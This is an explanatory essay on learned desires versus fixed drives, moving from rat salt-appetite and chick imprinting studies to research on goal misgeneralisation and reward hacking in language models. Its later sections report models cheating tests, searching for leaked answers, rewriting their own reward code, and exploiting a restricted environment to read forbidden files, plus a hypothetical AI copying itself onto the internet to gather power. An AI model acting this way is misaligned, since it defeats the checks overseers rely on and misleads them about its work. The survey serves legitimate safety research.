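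After at least 50 pairings, Robinson and Berridge injected the rats with drugs that made their bodies respond as though they were short of sodium, which none of them had ever been. The next day the levers appeared again, at first without any liquid. The rats went to the salt lever as soon as they saw it and began to sniff and gnaw it, although salt at this strength had only ever disgusted them.

The simple learning rule for the bakery customer cannot explain why these rats wanted the lever before tasting anything. Suppose the lever has a learned value of −2, and salt is now worth +3 to the rat. With a learning rate of one half, the lever would still be worth −2 when it first appears. Its value would rise to 0.5 after one taste of salt and 1.75 after a second.

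Robinson and Berridge use an equation from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009). Leaving out rewards that come later, it is

wanting = r + log κ,

where r is the learned value and κ represents the body's present state. In the normal state κ is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the lever stays at −2. If κ rises to about 150, its natural logarithm is 5 and the lever is suddenly worth 3. But the same increase for every cue would also have made the sugar lever more attractive, and the rats' interest in that lever and in the control lever did not rise. The rats must therefore have remembered that this particular lever meant saltiness. The world model supplied the sensation, and the drive evaluated it afresh.

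This would solve Turner's problem for salt, because the taste reaches the brain through fixed nerves even though the idea of the lever does not. The drive's response to that taste also reverses. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) reports that dopamine neurons in rats were less active than usual when the animals tasted salt. After sodium depletion, they responded more strongly to salt than they previously had to sugar. Learning had not changed the drive, which followed a fixed rule that depends on the body's needs. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) models this reversal with the homeostatic theory of reward.

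Not every learned desire followed the drive so quickly. Robinson and Berridge cite experiments in which rats with a new appetite for salt did not perform an action that would get them salt until they had tasted it in that state. Apparently, seeing a cue can call up a sensation whose appeal depends on the current drive, while a decision about what to do may still rely on an old estimate of the reward's value. When the rats' sodium returned to normal, the lever also attracted them much less, again without their tasting the strong solution anew.

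The result is a reason to doubt that a learned aversion will restrain a drive, since dozens of unpleasant experiences did not keep the rats averse once their bodily state changed. Robinson and Berridge suggest that drugs could likewise make someone crave an experience they know to be unpleasant, though they did not test any addictive drug. Byrnes's policy of never smoking might still work, because a cigarette packet can't remind someone who has never smoked of how smoking feels. By the standard of survival, the rats were right to start wanting salt, since an animal short of sodium needs it however nasty it used to taste.

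### What a chick takes for its mother

The taste of salt stays the same for life. A newly hatched gosling has a harder task, because it must learn to follow one particular bird. In nature it nearly always attaches to its mother, but it can also attach to a boot or a box. Biologists call this kind of learning *filial imprinting*.

Byrnes imagines that a gosling has a crude detector that responds to anything roughly mother-like between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching. Whatever the gosling sees when the detector responds becomes the training example for a learned "mother" predictor. The predictor then stops learning, and its output rewards the gosling for staying close. Byrnes says he has not read the imprinting literature deeply and offers this mainly as practice in thinking about such circuits.

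Experiments on domestic chicks support the division between detector and learner. In the 1980s Gabriel Horn, Mark Johnson, Johan Bolhuis and colleagues kept chicks in the dark after hatching, then showed them either a rotating red box or a stuffed hen. The chicks came to prefer whichever they had seen. But chicks that had seen neither also developed a preference for the hen, as long as they had been able to move about. This inborn preference depended mainly on seeing a head and neck, and a stuffed polecat attracted them about as well as a hen. Damage to one part of the forebrain impaired what chicks had learned about the box but did not remove their attraction to the hen.

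These experiments also suggest that Byrnes's cut-off is too strict. Bolhuis and a colleague found in 1988 that chicks that had first learned to prefer the box could later switch to the hen, while chicks that started with the hen were much less likely to switch to the box. An inborn bias can therefore continue to shift a mistaken attachment towards a more suitable object.

Early on, a chick can take whoever arrives first for its mother. Conservationists have used this to lead young cranes on migration behind ultralight aircraft, which exploited the birds' drive but helped them, judged by reproductive fitness. As the chick learns one face well, it becomes harder to deceive and no longer accepts a polecat. Turner would add that a chick can see its mother, so imprinting does not show that genes can find an abstract concept.

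### Caring about people who are absent

People can feel compassion for someone they have only read about. Byrnes proposes an explanation in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (third version, May 2026). Inborn circuits respond to faces, voices and ways of walking by switching on a signal that means roughly "I am thinking of another person". A predictor learns which thoughts go with that signal, so the thought of an absent friend can switch it on too.

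The brain also needs to know what the friend is feeling. People learn, for example, to connect their concept of stress with stress in their own bodies. Byrnes suggests that when a stressed colleague, Zoe, walks in, your attention leaves your own body for a fraction of a second. If the concept of stress is active at that instant, it concerns Zoe, but it travels along a path the brainstem can already interpret. If Zoe is a friend, her distress is unpleasant to you and her pleasure is rewarding. If she is an enemy, these reactions reverse, which produces spite.

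According to Byrnes, the predictor updates only when another person is present, and at other times it responds without updating. Suppose you have learned to feel −4 at a friend's distress, and you imagine that distress 20 times while alone. The detector registers nobody, so the correct response appears to be zero each time. If the predictor learned from this at a rate of 0.1, the response would shrink to −4 × 0.9²⁰, or about −0.5. With learning switched off, it stays at −4 and you still care about the friend.

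Byrnes is confident about the inborn detectors and the predictors, fairly confident about the reading of feelings, and much less sure about the circuit for compassion. Nobody has found the signal for "thinking of another person". He guesses that it is in the hypothalamus and suggests looking for it by tracing where the face detectors send their output. His account fits the finding that rats will free a trapped rat only if they feel friendly towards it, but he concedes that a simpler mechanism could explain this, such as a rat finding another rat's happy squeaks rewarding.

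### The button and the AI that is never caught

Byrnes uses this mechanism to explain why two cases differ in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*. In the first, an all-powerful being offers him a button. Pressing it puts a speck of dust in the eye of an alien too far away ever to affect him, and saves 100,000 people from catching HIV. He presses it. The offers get worse every day. On the tenth day, the button would destroy a planet of billions of happy aliens and get his wife a small bubble tea. He refuses, even though nobody would ever find out.

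In the second case, an AI in training sometimes breaks a rule to get what it wants, and nobody notices. Its reward depends only on what others can observe, so the rule-breaking is rewarded. Training strengthens the habit, and the AI moves from small evasions to copying itself onto the internet and gathering power.

Some invented numbers show how a better world model could contribute. Suppose breaking a rule brings the AI a reward of 1, and getting caught brings a penalty of 50. If the chance of getting caught is 5%, the average result is 1 − 2.5 = −1.5, and training discourages breaking the rule. An AI that predicts its supervisors better might reduce the chance to 1%, which raises the average to +0.5 even though its drive has not changed. If merely thinking about the harm also brought a penalty of 4, as in the example of the distressed friend, the average would be −3.5 at that 1% chance,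 and −3 if the AI could never be caught.

This is why Byrnes thinks a safe reward has to depend partly on what the agent is thinking. He doesn't think this is enough, because curiosity also depends on thoughts and makes the problem worse. An agent can also avoid the penalty for harming others by not thinking about its victims. Byrnes says that people exposed to too much suffering sometimes shut the sufferer out.

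The button case also relies on one thoughtful person's reaction. A reader of Byrnes's essay pointed out in a comment that slave owners saw suffering every day without much compassion, and that concern for all distant strangers is a recent idea. Byrnes's circuit allows for both, because it can respond to someone as an enemy or barely respond. It explains how a person could care about invisible aliens, but it does not predict that most people will.

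### Too much updating or too little

Byrnes uses the term *sculpting* for the continual adjustment of desires towards reward. The rule-breaking AI is over-sculpted, since its desires have come to fit the mistakes in its reward function. Freezing its desires while it keeps learning facts would avoid this but lead to under-sculpting, which causes other problems.

One problem is that the learned desires depend on what the learner happens to experience early. A gosling that sees a boot at the wrong moment, for example, may imprint on it. An AI's desires might depend on the order of its training examples, or even on the random numbers used to initialize its network. With over-sculpting, people can at least read the reward function and try to work out what would score highly. Byrnes considers this dependence on early experience minor compared with the next problem.

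An agent's concepts keep changing even if its desires are fixed. Suppose engineers find the concept "human flourishing" in an AI, make it intensely desirable and lock in that desire. Later the AI meets a case that fits only some parts of the concept, such as persuading an unhappy religious fundamentalist to give up their faith. A person who was unsure would think it over and see how each possibility felt, guided by their inborn social reactions. Byrnes fears that an AI without such reactions might decide almost at random, or lose interest in flourishing altogether.

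Byrnes thinks the danger is easy to miss because "flourishing" partly just means "good". When people ask whether some strange future counts as flourishing, they consult their own values, so the answers always seem sensible. One objection is that language models already reason quite well about strange cases using moral ideas learned from text. Byrnes replies that science fiction has covered most of the cases people think to try, so they aren't new to the model. That may be true, but it makes his claim hard to test, since any example people can describe may already have appeared in a story.

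Stopping the learning early may not preserve a good desire, since the AI may not have learned one yet. Byrnes expects an AI to learn "don't get caught misleading people" before "don't mislead people", because people's annoyance when they notice they have been misled is the more immediate signal.

### When the model itself is replaced

In 2011 Peter de Blanc, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called a more extreme version of this problem an *ontological crisis*. An ontology is the set of things an agent's model includes. If the agent's goal refers to those things and a better model leaves them out, the goal no longer has a definite meaning. The agent cannot use its improved knowledge until something translates the goal into the new model's terms.

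De Blanc's proposal was to match the states of the old and new models so that the two make predictions that are as similar as possible, and to carry the values across. The litter robot shows what could go wrong. Its old model has only litter, worth 1, and other objects, worth 0. A new model also recognises wrappers that picnickers are still using. These are light, crinkly and easy to put in a bin, so suppose the matching procedure treats them as 80% litter. The new value is

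0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8,

and the robot starts taking people's lunches. The translation preserves what the old model could predict, which need not be what the designer cared about.

If an agent's goal refers only to its sensor readings, the goal keeps its meaning when the agent's theories change, because new theories do not change the readings. But the agent can fake its readings, as with Ring and Orseau's delusion box. Everitt and colleagues propose basing reward on the agent's beliefs instead, which makes the goal depend on a changing model again. Designers who protect a drive against either faked readings or changes in the model may therefore expose it to the other problem.

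People seem to manage such changes fairly well. They still love their dogs after learning that dogs are made of cells, and Pope points out that studying quantum physics does not usually destroy anyone's morals. He thinks this is because a learner always uses many overlapping models, so its values have carried over between models many times before a major change arrives. This is plausible for dogs, since the old concept remains useful alongside the new one. It is less reassuring when the learner finds that the old concept was confused. Some people, for example, have a moral crisis when they stop believing in free will.

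### Agents that learn the wrong goal from the right reward

The litter robot's old goal was sound until its model changed, but an agent can also learn a wrong goal from a correct reward. In *goal misgeneralisation*, the agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues something that was only correlated with reward during training. Byrnes treats this as the counterpart of reward hacking. Desires go wrong in goal misgeneralisation because they have not updated, and in reward hacking because they have.

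In 2022 Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end, still dodging obstacles skilfully. In another game, an agent was rewarded for opening chests, and it needed keys to open them. Keys were scarce during training, and the agent developed a desire for them. When keys were plentiful, it kept collecting more than it could use and even tried to reach the pictures of keys in the display of what it was carrying.

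Rohin Shah and colleagues at DeepMind published a similar result the same year. Their agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When they replaced the expert with a guide that visited them in the wrong order, the agent followed the guide and collected penalties.

More varied training helps because the coin is no longer always at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin in even a small share of training levels made the failure much less common. But if only one level in 10,000 separates the coin from the end, an agent that always runs to the end loses a whole coin in that level but an average of only 0.0001 coins per level, so ordinary training does little to correct this. In 2025 Karim Abdel Sadek, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues tested methods that search for levels where the agent falls furthest short of the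 best possible score. These methods reduced goal misgeneralisation in simple grid worlds but did not always prevent it.

None of these experiments improved an agent's world model while holding its training fixed, so they cannot show whether understanding the world better makes the failure rarer. Language models contain far more knowledge than these agents, and their mistakes can spread further. In a study published in *Nature* in January 2026, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. This did not happen when the requests in the training examples said that the flawed code was for a security class.

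Betley and colleagues trained the model to imitate examples, without a reward, but Anthropic reported a related result from reinforcement learning in November 2025. A model that learned to cheat on programming tests also became more likely to deceive and sabotage in other situations. When the researchers told it during training that cheating was acceptable, it cheated just as much but misbehaved far less in other ways. The same rewarded behaviour can therefore lead to different desires, depending on what the agent takes it to mean. An agent with a richer world model can find more possible meanings in the same behaviour, both good and bad.

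### What each side should expect

If Byrnes is right, an agent that keeps adjusting its desires will pursue more of the things its reward function wrongly rewards as its world model improves. An agent that has stopped adjusting its desires may behave well for a long time, then go wrong when it has to rethink its concepts. An agent with a drive like human compassion should do better than either, provided it keeps meeting real people who can correct its idea of them.

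Turner and Pope should expect learned desires to depend less and less on the drive. An agent with wide experience should keep its desires as its world model changes, and failures like the one in CoinRun should become rarer as training becomes more varied. The agent's desires would still be only as good as what it first learned from reward.

By contrast, the critic in LeCun's design is meant to predict a fixed cost, so a better critic should make the machine's choices follow that cost more closely. Designers would then have less reason to worry about learned desires drifting and more reason to get the cost right.

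The salt experiment suggests that learned desires closely follow the drive, but salt is an easy case because saltiness remains the same sensation however much a rat learns. Fairness has no equally stable counterpart, unless other people's approval serves as one, as Byrnes believes.

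## What artificial agents do when they grow under a fixed reward

Computer scientists can make an artificial agent larger while changing little else about it, whereas nobody can enlarge a rat's brain without changing the rest of the animal. They write a reward with a known flaw, train small and large agents on it, and compare them by a second score that plays no part in training. The reward is the agent's fixed drive, and the second score, or *true score*, represents what the designer wanted. If fixed drives become more dangerous as agents grow, larger agents should collect more reward while their true score falls.

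### Nine flawed rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt made the first systematic study of this kind in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: driving cars through traffic, setting social-distancing rules in an epidemic, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and flying a plane in the Atari game Riverraid. They kept each task and reward the same, made the agent's neural networks between 100 and 10,000 times larger, and measured both the flawed reward the agent earned and how well it did the intended task.

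| Task | Flaw in the reward | True score as the networks grew |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | Did not fall |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Fell abruptly |
| Traffic | Counts speed instead of journey time | Fell abruptly |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the junction | Fell abruptly |
| Epidemic | Too little weight on health | Did not fall |
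| Epidemic | Ignores political cost | Fell abruptly |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | Did not fall |
| Riverraid | Penalises shooting | Rose |
| Insulin | Counts health risk instead of cost | Fell, but not abruptly |

The true score fell in five cases. In four of them it dropped suddenly once the networks passed a certain size, and the agent began to behave differently. Someone who had watched only the smaller agents would have had little warning of the change.

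One of these sudden drops happened where a slip road joins a highway. The designers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Small agents let their car merge, which slightly slowed the traffic behind it. Larger agents kept the car stopped on the slip road.

An example with invented numbers shows why this earns more reward. Suppose 19 cars are on the highway, one is waiting to join, and each has a kilometre to go. If the car merges, all 20 travel at 20 metres per second and take 50 seconds. If it stays put, the other 19 travel at 25 metres per second and take 40 seconds. The average speed across all 20 cars rises from 20 to 23.75 metres per second. But if the waiting car takes ten minutes to arrive, the average journey time rises from 50 to 68 seconds.

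The true score did not fall in the other four cases. In Riverraid, one reward was for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and the true score was the game's own points. An agent that avoids shooting might seem bound to lose points. Instead, larger agents flew better, survived longer and earned points by passing checkpoints. (Some agents also found a bug that holds the plane still at the start of a level while the game runs on.)

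The kind of flaw in a reward seems to matter. The true score fell under only one of the four rewards that included everything the designers cared about but weighted something wrongly. It fell under four of the five that left out a consideration, replaced it with another or measured only part of the road. Nine cases are too few to establish a rule, but a designer might worry more about what a reward omits than about its exact weights.

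Two of the five falls also depend on a debatable choice of true score. In the epidemic, larger agents imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both hospital use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as worse because people may resent restrictions when they see few signs of disease. With insulin, the true score was the cost of treatment. Larger agents did more to protect the patient from dangerously low blood sugar, which many patients would consider an improvement even at a higher cost. At the study's prices of $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, preventing one visit pays for about 4,200 units, and the larger agents evidently used more than that for each visit prevented.

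Making an agent larger can also have a different effect from training it longer or giving it better information. Under the Riverraid reward that gave too little weight to smooth movement, larger networks did not lower the true score, but longer training lowered it after an early rise. In the epidemic task, more testing gave the agent better information about infections. Its reward stayed about the same, and its true score fell slightly.

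This last result comes closest to a test of modelling capacity, but none of these agents planned with a learned world model. They learned which actions led to reward, and a larger network let them learn more complicated behaviour. The study is good evidence that more capable agents can do worse under a flawed reward, but weaker evidence that better prediction causes this.

### Pursuing a reward model too far

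Nobody can write a rule that recognises every good answer from a chatbot. Developers therefore ask people to compare pairs of answers, and train a *reward model* to predict which answer people will prefer. They then use these predictions as the reward when training the chatbot. While the reward model stays frozen, it acts as a fixed drive, like the frozen network in Byrnes's version of LeCun's cost module.

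In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced expensive human judgements with the scores of a large reward model, which they treated as the true scores. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to imitate it from 90,000 comparisons. They then used one of these smaller models to optimize a language model's answers in one of two ways. Either the language model wrote n answers and the reward model picked the best, which widens the search without changing what the language model has learned, or they trained the language model on the reward model's scores with reinforcement learning.

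Let d be the square root of the *KL divergence*, a standard measure of how far the model's answers have moved from those it gave at the start. The true score followed the curves

best of n: R = d × (α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β log d),

where α describes the early improvement and β how quickly it turns into a loss. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2. In the best-of-n version, the true score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. By the time d reaches 5, the whole gain has gone. Gao and colleagues settled on this formula after trying up to 1,000 answers, and it went on to predict the results for up to 60,000.

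Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in the true score to a breakdown at extremes, as with the sweetness drive, because normally distributed chance errors would have slowed the score's rise without reversing it. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the language model could be optimized further against them before the true score began to fall. In the example, halving β to 0.1 doubles both the distance to the peak and its height.

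Making the language model larger had a much weaker effect. The team compared models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger model gave better answers at the start and gained less from training, but its true score peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between its reward and its true score was almost the same. This surprised Gao and colleagues, who had thought a larger model might reach the harmful region sooner. The result fits poorly with the pessimistic view, because greater knowledge apparently did no harm, although the wider search did. But the team tested only two sizes, and warned that their models were not capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately.

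The original study found no neat rule for how much the amount of human feedback matters. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one and test it with a true-score model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of up to 4 billion. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the designers allow, the best achievable gain is roughly proportional to

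√min(log M, K).

In the simplest version, a thousand comparisons give a log M of 6.9, so moving further than that from the starting model brings no further gain and risks a loss. Doubling the useful distance takes a million comparisons and raises the gain by only 41%. More evidence about what people want makes a drive safer to pursue, but the amount required grows very quickly.

### Does a larger language model hack more?

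Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, that reward hacking "gets worse as models get smarter". They reason that rewards compress many human values into one number, and more capable models are better at finding what the compression has lost. Experiments that vary model size under the same reward show less uniform results.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found no effect of model size on how fast hacking grew in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters to answer medical questions. A separate language model, the *verifier*, graded each answer against a checklist and gave credit for each item it judged satisfied. Every 25 steps, the researchers measured the share of newly credited items that all three of a set of stronger models rejected. With a weak verifier,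 this share started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points at every model size.

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained story-writing models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters with 4-billion-parameter judges, and used a 32-billion-parameter judge for the true score. Larger writers did better when the smaller judge gave its verdict directly. When it reasoned first, the largest writer reached the highest peak but began to decline after about 130 training steps, compared with about 320 for a writer half its size. The direct and reasoning judges were also trained differently, so the reasoning itself may not have caused the difference.

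The true score in that study may also have been flawed, since it came from a large model standing in for human readers, and such a model can favor odd features too. In one of the successful runs, 94% of the stories at the peak began with the same line. A different judge compared a small sample of stories from models trained with the two kinds of judge and showed no clear preference.

Experiments in small text-based worlds give another mixed result. One task in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) offers a shortcut that is penalized only when a supervisor is present. Two of the three trained agents with 7 billion parameters earned a reward of about 25 but scored about 10 by the designers' standard. With 14 billion parameters, the figures were about 40 and 25, though those runs had not finished. The larger agents still took the forbidden shortcut, but they did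 better by the designers' standard.

In another of these worlds, a boat is meant to go round a track and earns reward whenever it crosses an arrow in the right direction. Trained agents of every size learned to step back and forth over one arrow, which earned a reward of about 22 and a true score near zero. A much larger model without this training completed laps, with a reward of 24 and a true score of 48. Because the two behaviours earn almost the same reward, training on it would not push a model that already tends to complete laps to stop, and would do little to change one that starts out stepping back and forth.

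The strongest effect of size appears in programming. A common reward is the share of tests a program passes, so a program that successfully cheats the tests earns as much as a correct one. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows mathematically how such a reward can rise while correctness falls. For example, if 50% of a model's answers are correct and 10% are successful cheats, 60% pass the tests. If training changes these shares to 30% and 50%, 80% pass.

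Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained models of different sizes with the same reward, tasks and training budget. The models were given an incomplete set of tests with three loopholes. For example, a program could return an object defined as equal to any correct answer. By the end of training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model hacked the tests 8% of the time, the 7-billion model 48% and the 14-billion model 65%. In the main run, the share of full tests passed rose to 49%, then fell to 12%.

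At each stage of training, the researchers also asked each model whether a given program was correct, whether it would pass limited tests, and what loophole it used. In the main run, the model began to judge correctness around step 27, to predict test results around step 47, and to explain loopholes around step 103. Sustained hacking began around step 164. For programs that cheated, the smallest model answered all three questions well only 10% of the time, compared with 78% for the 14-billion-parameter model.

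When Beigi and colleagues suppressed the patterns of activity associated with this knowledge, hacking fell by 26 percentage points. On problems without tests to exploit, the model's accuracy barely changed, from 61% to 59%. This is the best evidence that understanding the reward process can itself increase hacking, though the intervention also produced more ordinary failures. Models that understood a loophole did not always use it. An instruction-trained version of Llama 3 was the best at explaining the cheats but hacked less than the other instruction-trained models.

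These studies may have reached different results because one trick takes more knowledge than the other. Almost any language model can write a long, vague answer that a weak verifier will accept, so a larger one has little advantage. Creating an object that compares as equal to everything requires knowledge of how tests work, which the smallest programming model apparently lacked. If this is right, growth is most dangerous when the flaws in a reward are hard to find, because small agents will appear to behave well under it.

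### Hacking rates across generations

Companies now have models far larger than the ones in these experiments. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes models from several developers that exploited bugs in scoring code to get impossibly high scores. METR adds that these models knew users did not want this and disavowed cheating when asked. This is a problem for the hope that understanding what users want will be enough to keep an agent honest.

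Newer and more capable models do not always hack more. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gave models the same tool-use tasks and recorded how often they succeeded and how often they used an exploit.

| Model | Tasks completed | Exploit rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 82.0% | 0.6% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% |
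| Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | 76.1% | 0.8% |

DeepSeek-R1-Zero had the highest cheating rate in the study, at 13.9%. The most successful models in the table cheated least, but they were trained differently from the others. Between generations, a developer may change the reward, close loopholes and train the model specifically not to cheat. The figures therefore show that companies can reduce cheating while capability rises, but not what would happen if the reward stayed the same.

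Task difficulty also complicates the comparison. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five leading models in text games, and most hacked more as the games got harder. If a model cheats on 40% of the tasks it can't solve and none of the others, its overall cheating rate is 20% when it can solve half the tasks. A successor that can solve 90% would cheat on only 4% overall, even if it were just as likely to cheat when stuck. The rate may rise again when people give the successor harder work.

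That may be why the problem looks worse in *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), which tested models on hard programming problems they had not seen before. The study did not include OpenAI's GPT models, but nearly every model it tested tried to find the answer instead of working it out, mostly on the hardest problems. Models searched the project's history for the official fix, recovered deleted files, and looked elsewhere on the computer for a newer copy of the program. The paper suggests that the models learned to do this in training environments that leaked the answers, and kept doing it after the leaks were gone.

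Impossible tasks allow a better comparison across model generations because no model can solve them honestly. *Reward Hacking*, a web digest of Anthropic's tests, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 hacked 45% of impossible coding problems and the newer Claude Mythos Preview hacked 37.5%. When told not to hack, they still did so on 37.5% and 20% of the problems, respectively. This is progress, but hacking remains common, at least on impossible tasks.

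Companies' own reports also describe gradual improvement, with exceptions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes gains in programming and scientific reasoning over the previous version and "no new concerning alignment properties". In an earlier card, Anthropic judged Claude Sonnet 5 better aligned than its predecessor but less aligned than the company's more capable models. Claude Mythos 5.1 was a partial exception. Anthropic found it less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, and an outside tester saw it exploit a weakness in its restricted environment to read files it should not have been able to access.

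The same card reports that some unwanted actions, which were attempts to finish the user's task, occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored. A rate of 0.01% would still mean 100,000 cases in a billion outputs. Anthropic's cards are useful records of how particular products behave, but they cannot isolate the effect of a better world model, because Anthropic chose the tests and changed the training between models.

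### Does learning to hack spread?

An agent that learns to exploit one task may also exploit others. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), one programming model's hacking rate rose from 4% to 41% after training. The hacking also carried over to a second set of programming problems, where 5% to 40% of the solutions that passed the visible tests looked like exploits. The study found that larger models and those specialised in programming were more vulnerable.

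Agents that learn mild tricks can also go on to more serious ones. In 2024 Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious misconduct, beginning with flattery. In 45 of 32,768 trials of a new task, the model then rewrote the code that calculated its own reward, a form of reward tampering it had never practised. A model without the special training never did this in 100,000 trials.

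To look for effects outside programming, Beigi and colleagues took copies of a model saved at different stages of training and asked them general questions designed to reveal harmful attitudes. Copies that understood the test loopholes better also gave more misaligned answers, and differences in understanding accounted for 77% of the variation in misalignment. Both rose during training, so much of this correlation could be a shared trend. The researchers point out that understanding began to rise about 45 training steps before misalignment did, which fits the idea that understanding the loopholes leads to misalignment but does not prove it.

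Anthropic found in 2025 that a model misbehaved far less in other situations after being told that cheating was acceptable. This suggests that the spread of misbehavior depends on what the model takes the cheating to mean, so not every flawed reward automatically causes it.

### A flawed reward or a flawed prediction

An agent can also go wrong because its world model is mistaken. We can distinguish this from a flaw in the reward by comparing the reward the agent predicted with the reward it received. An agent with a poor model receives less than it predicted, while an agent with a flawed reward receives what it predicted but does something the designer didn't want.

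In 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent to predict a video game in which monsters throw fireballs, then had it practise entirely inside its own predictions. Because the predictions were flawed, the agent found ways of moving that stopped the imagined monsters from ever firing. Making the predictions more random made such tricks less dependable.

| Randomness of the predictions | Steps survived in the learned model | Steps survived in the real game |
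| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

When the world model's predictions were least random, the agent appeared to master the predicted game, but in the actual game it survived no longer than an agent that moved at random, about 210 steps. The agent was rewarded for survival, which was what the designers wanted, so the fault was entirely in the predictions and a more accurate world model would have helped. A more accurate model would not help the traffic agent, because the average speed really does rise when the car stays on the slip road.

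Çağatan and Zhao saw another misunderstanding when their agents had to cross an island without falling into the water. Entering the water and reaching the goal both end the game, and smaller agents confused the two. Since the agents lost a point for every step, drowning quickly also scored better than wandering. One of the 14-billion-parameter agents learned to reach the goal, but others of the same size did not.

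Ignorance can also make an agent look safe. In a task with an off switch, a good agent should not avoid the switch to earn more reward. One large language model got a true score of about 41 because it mistook the switch for an object to collect, walked into it and shut itself down. With a better world model, the agent would not make this mistake and might learn to go around the switch.

A flawed reward model has features of both kinds of failure. It is a mistaken prediction of what people want, which the designers can improve with more data. But the chatbot is trained with that prediction as its reward, so nothing the chatbot learns about the world will correct it.

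The cleanest test would improve only the world model while keeping a flawed reward and the planning method fixed. No published experiment seems to have done this. Sorg and colleagues made their bird plan further ahead, but they also searched for a new reward at every planning depth. The larger language models probably have better world models, but they also write better programs and have more ways to act.

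### Bounded rewards, uncertainty and restraint

Capping the reward kept the sweet-eating agent from seeking ever more sugar, but a cap does much less to prevent reward hacking, because a fake answer can earn the maximum reward. Mahmoud and colleagues used a reward that could not exceed 1, as did Beigi and colleagues, and hacking was common in both experiments.

Another remedy is to reduce the reward when there are signs that it may be wrong, such as disagreement between reward models. Suppose three reward models score an ordinary answer at 6, 6 and 6, and a strange one at 12, 3 and 9. The strange answer has the higher average, 8, but its scores have a standard deviation of 4.6. If the agent subtracts one standard deviation from each average, the strange answer falls to 3.4, below the ordinary answer, which stays at 6.

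Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, reports that a method of this kind reduced hacking incidents by up to 93.6%. The method combines disagreement among the agent's own value estimates with disagreement among people who rate its behaviour. The tests used small grid worlds and simulated robots, and three programs stood in for the human raters. The method also assumes that disagreement is greatest where the reward is most wrong. If all three reward models in the example gave a flattering falsehood a 9, the penalty would be zero.

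Thomas Coste and colleagues repeated Gao's language model experiment with several reward models, combined cautiously, and nearly eliminated the decline when choosing the best of n answers. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found that groups of reward models reduce reward hacking in language models but do not end it, because the models in a group often make the same mistakes.

Designers can also keep an agent close to its starting behaviour. Gao and colleagues found that a penalty for moving away from that behaviour had about the same effect as stopping training early. Too much restraint prevents improvement as well as hacking. When Raychev and colleagues weakened a similar restraint from 0.1 to 0.002, the best true rating of their story writers rose from 357 to 1,122. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues,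 2026) describes a more selective approach, which lets the model change only in directions taken from clean training. This delayed the use of shortcuts in mathematics problems and better preserved the model's performance.

Telling a model to behave has mixed results. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, instructions to follow the rules reduced hacking but did not end it. But *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists a task on which the hacking rate was 80% with the original instructions and 95% when the model was asked to use only methods the designer probably intended.

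### Rewards that improve with the agent

Some of the clearest gains have come from using a better judge. With the weak verifier that Mahmoud and colleagues first used, the share of new credit that the expert panel rejected climbed to 65% in medicine and 75% in science. When they replaced it with a verifier that agreed with the panel 92% of the time, that share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Story-writing models also improved when their judge was larger than they were. These judges stayed frozen during training, so a fixed reward can remain useful for longer if it is good enough at the start.

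Developers can also train a new reward model on the agent's latest behaviour. Gao and colleagues calculated what this should achieve if the same total distance d is divided into k stages with a fresh reward model for each. The true score should rise by

β × d × log k.

With α at 1, β at 0.3 and d at 10, using four stages instead of one would raise the result from 3.1 to 7.3. They did not test this prediction, which assumes that each new reward model is as good near the agent's current behaviour as the first was near its starting behaviour.

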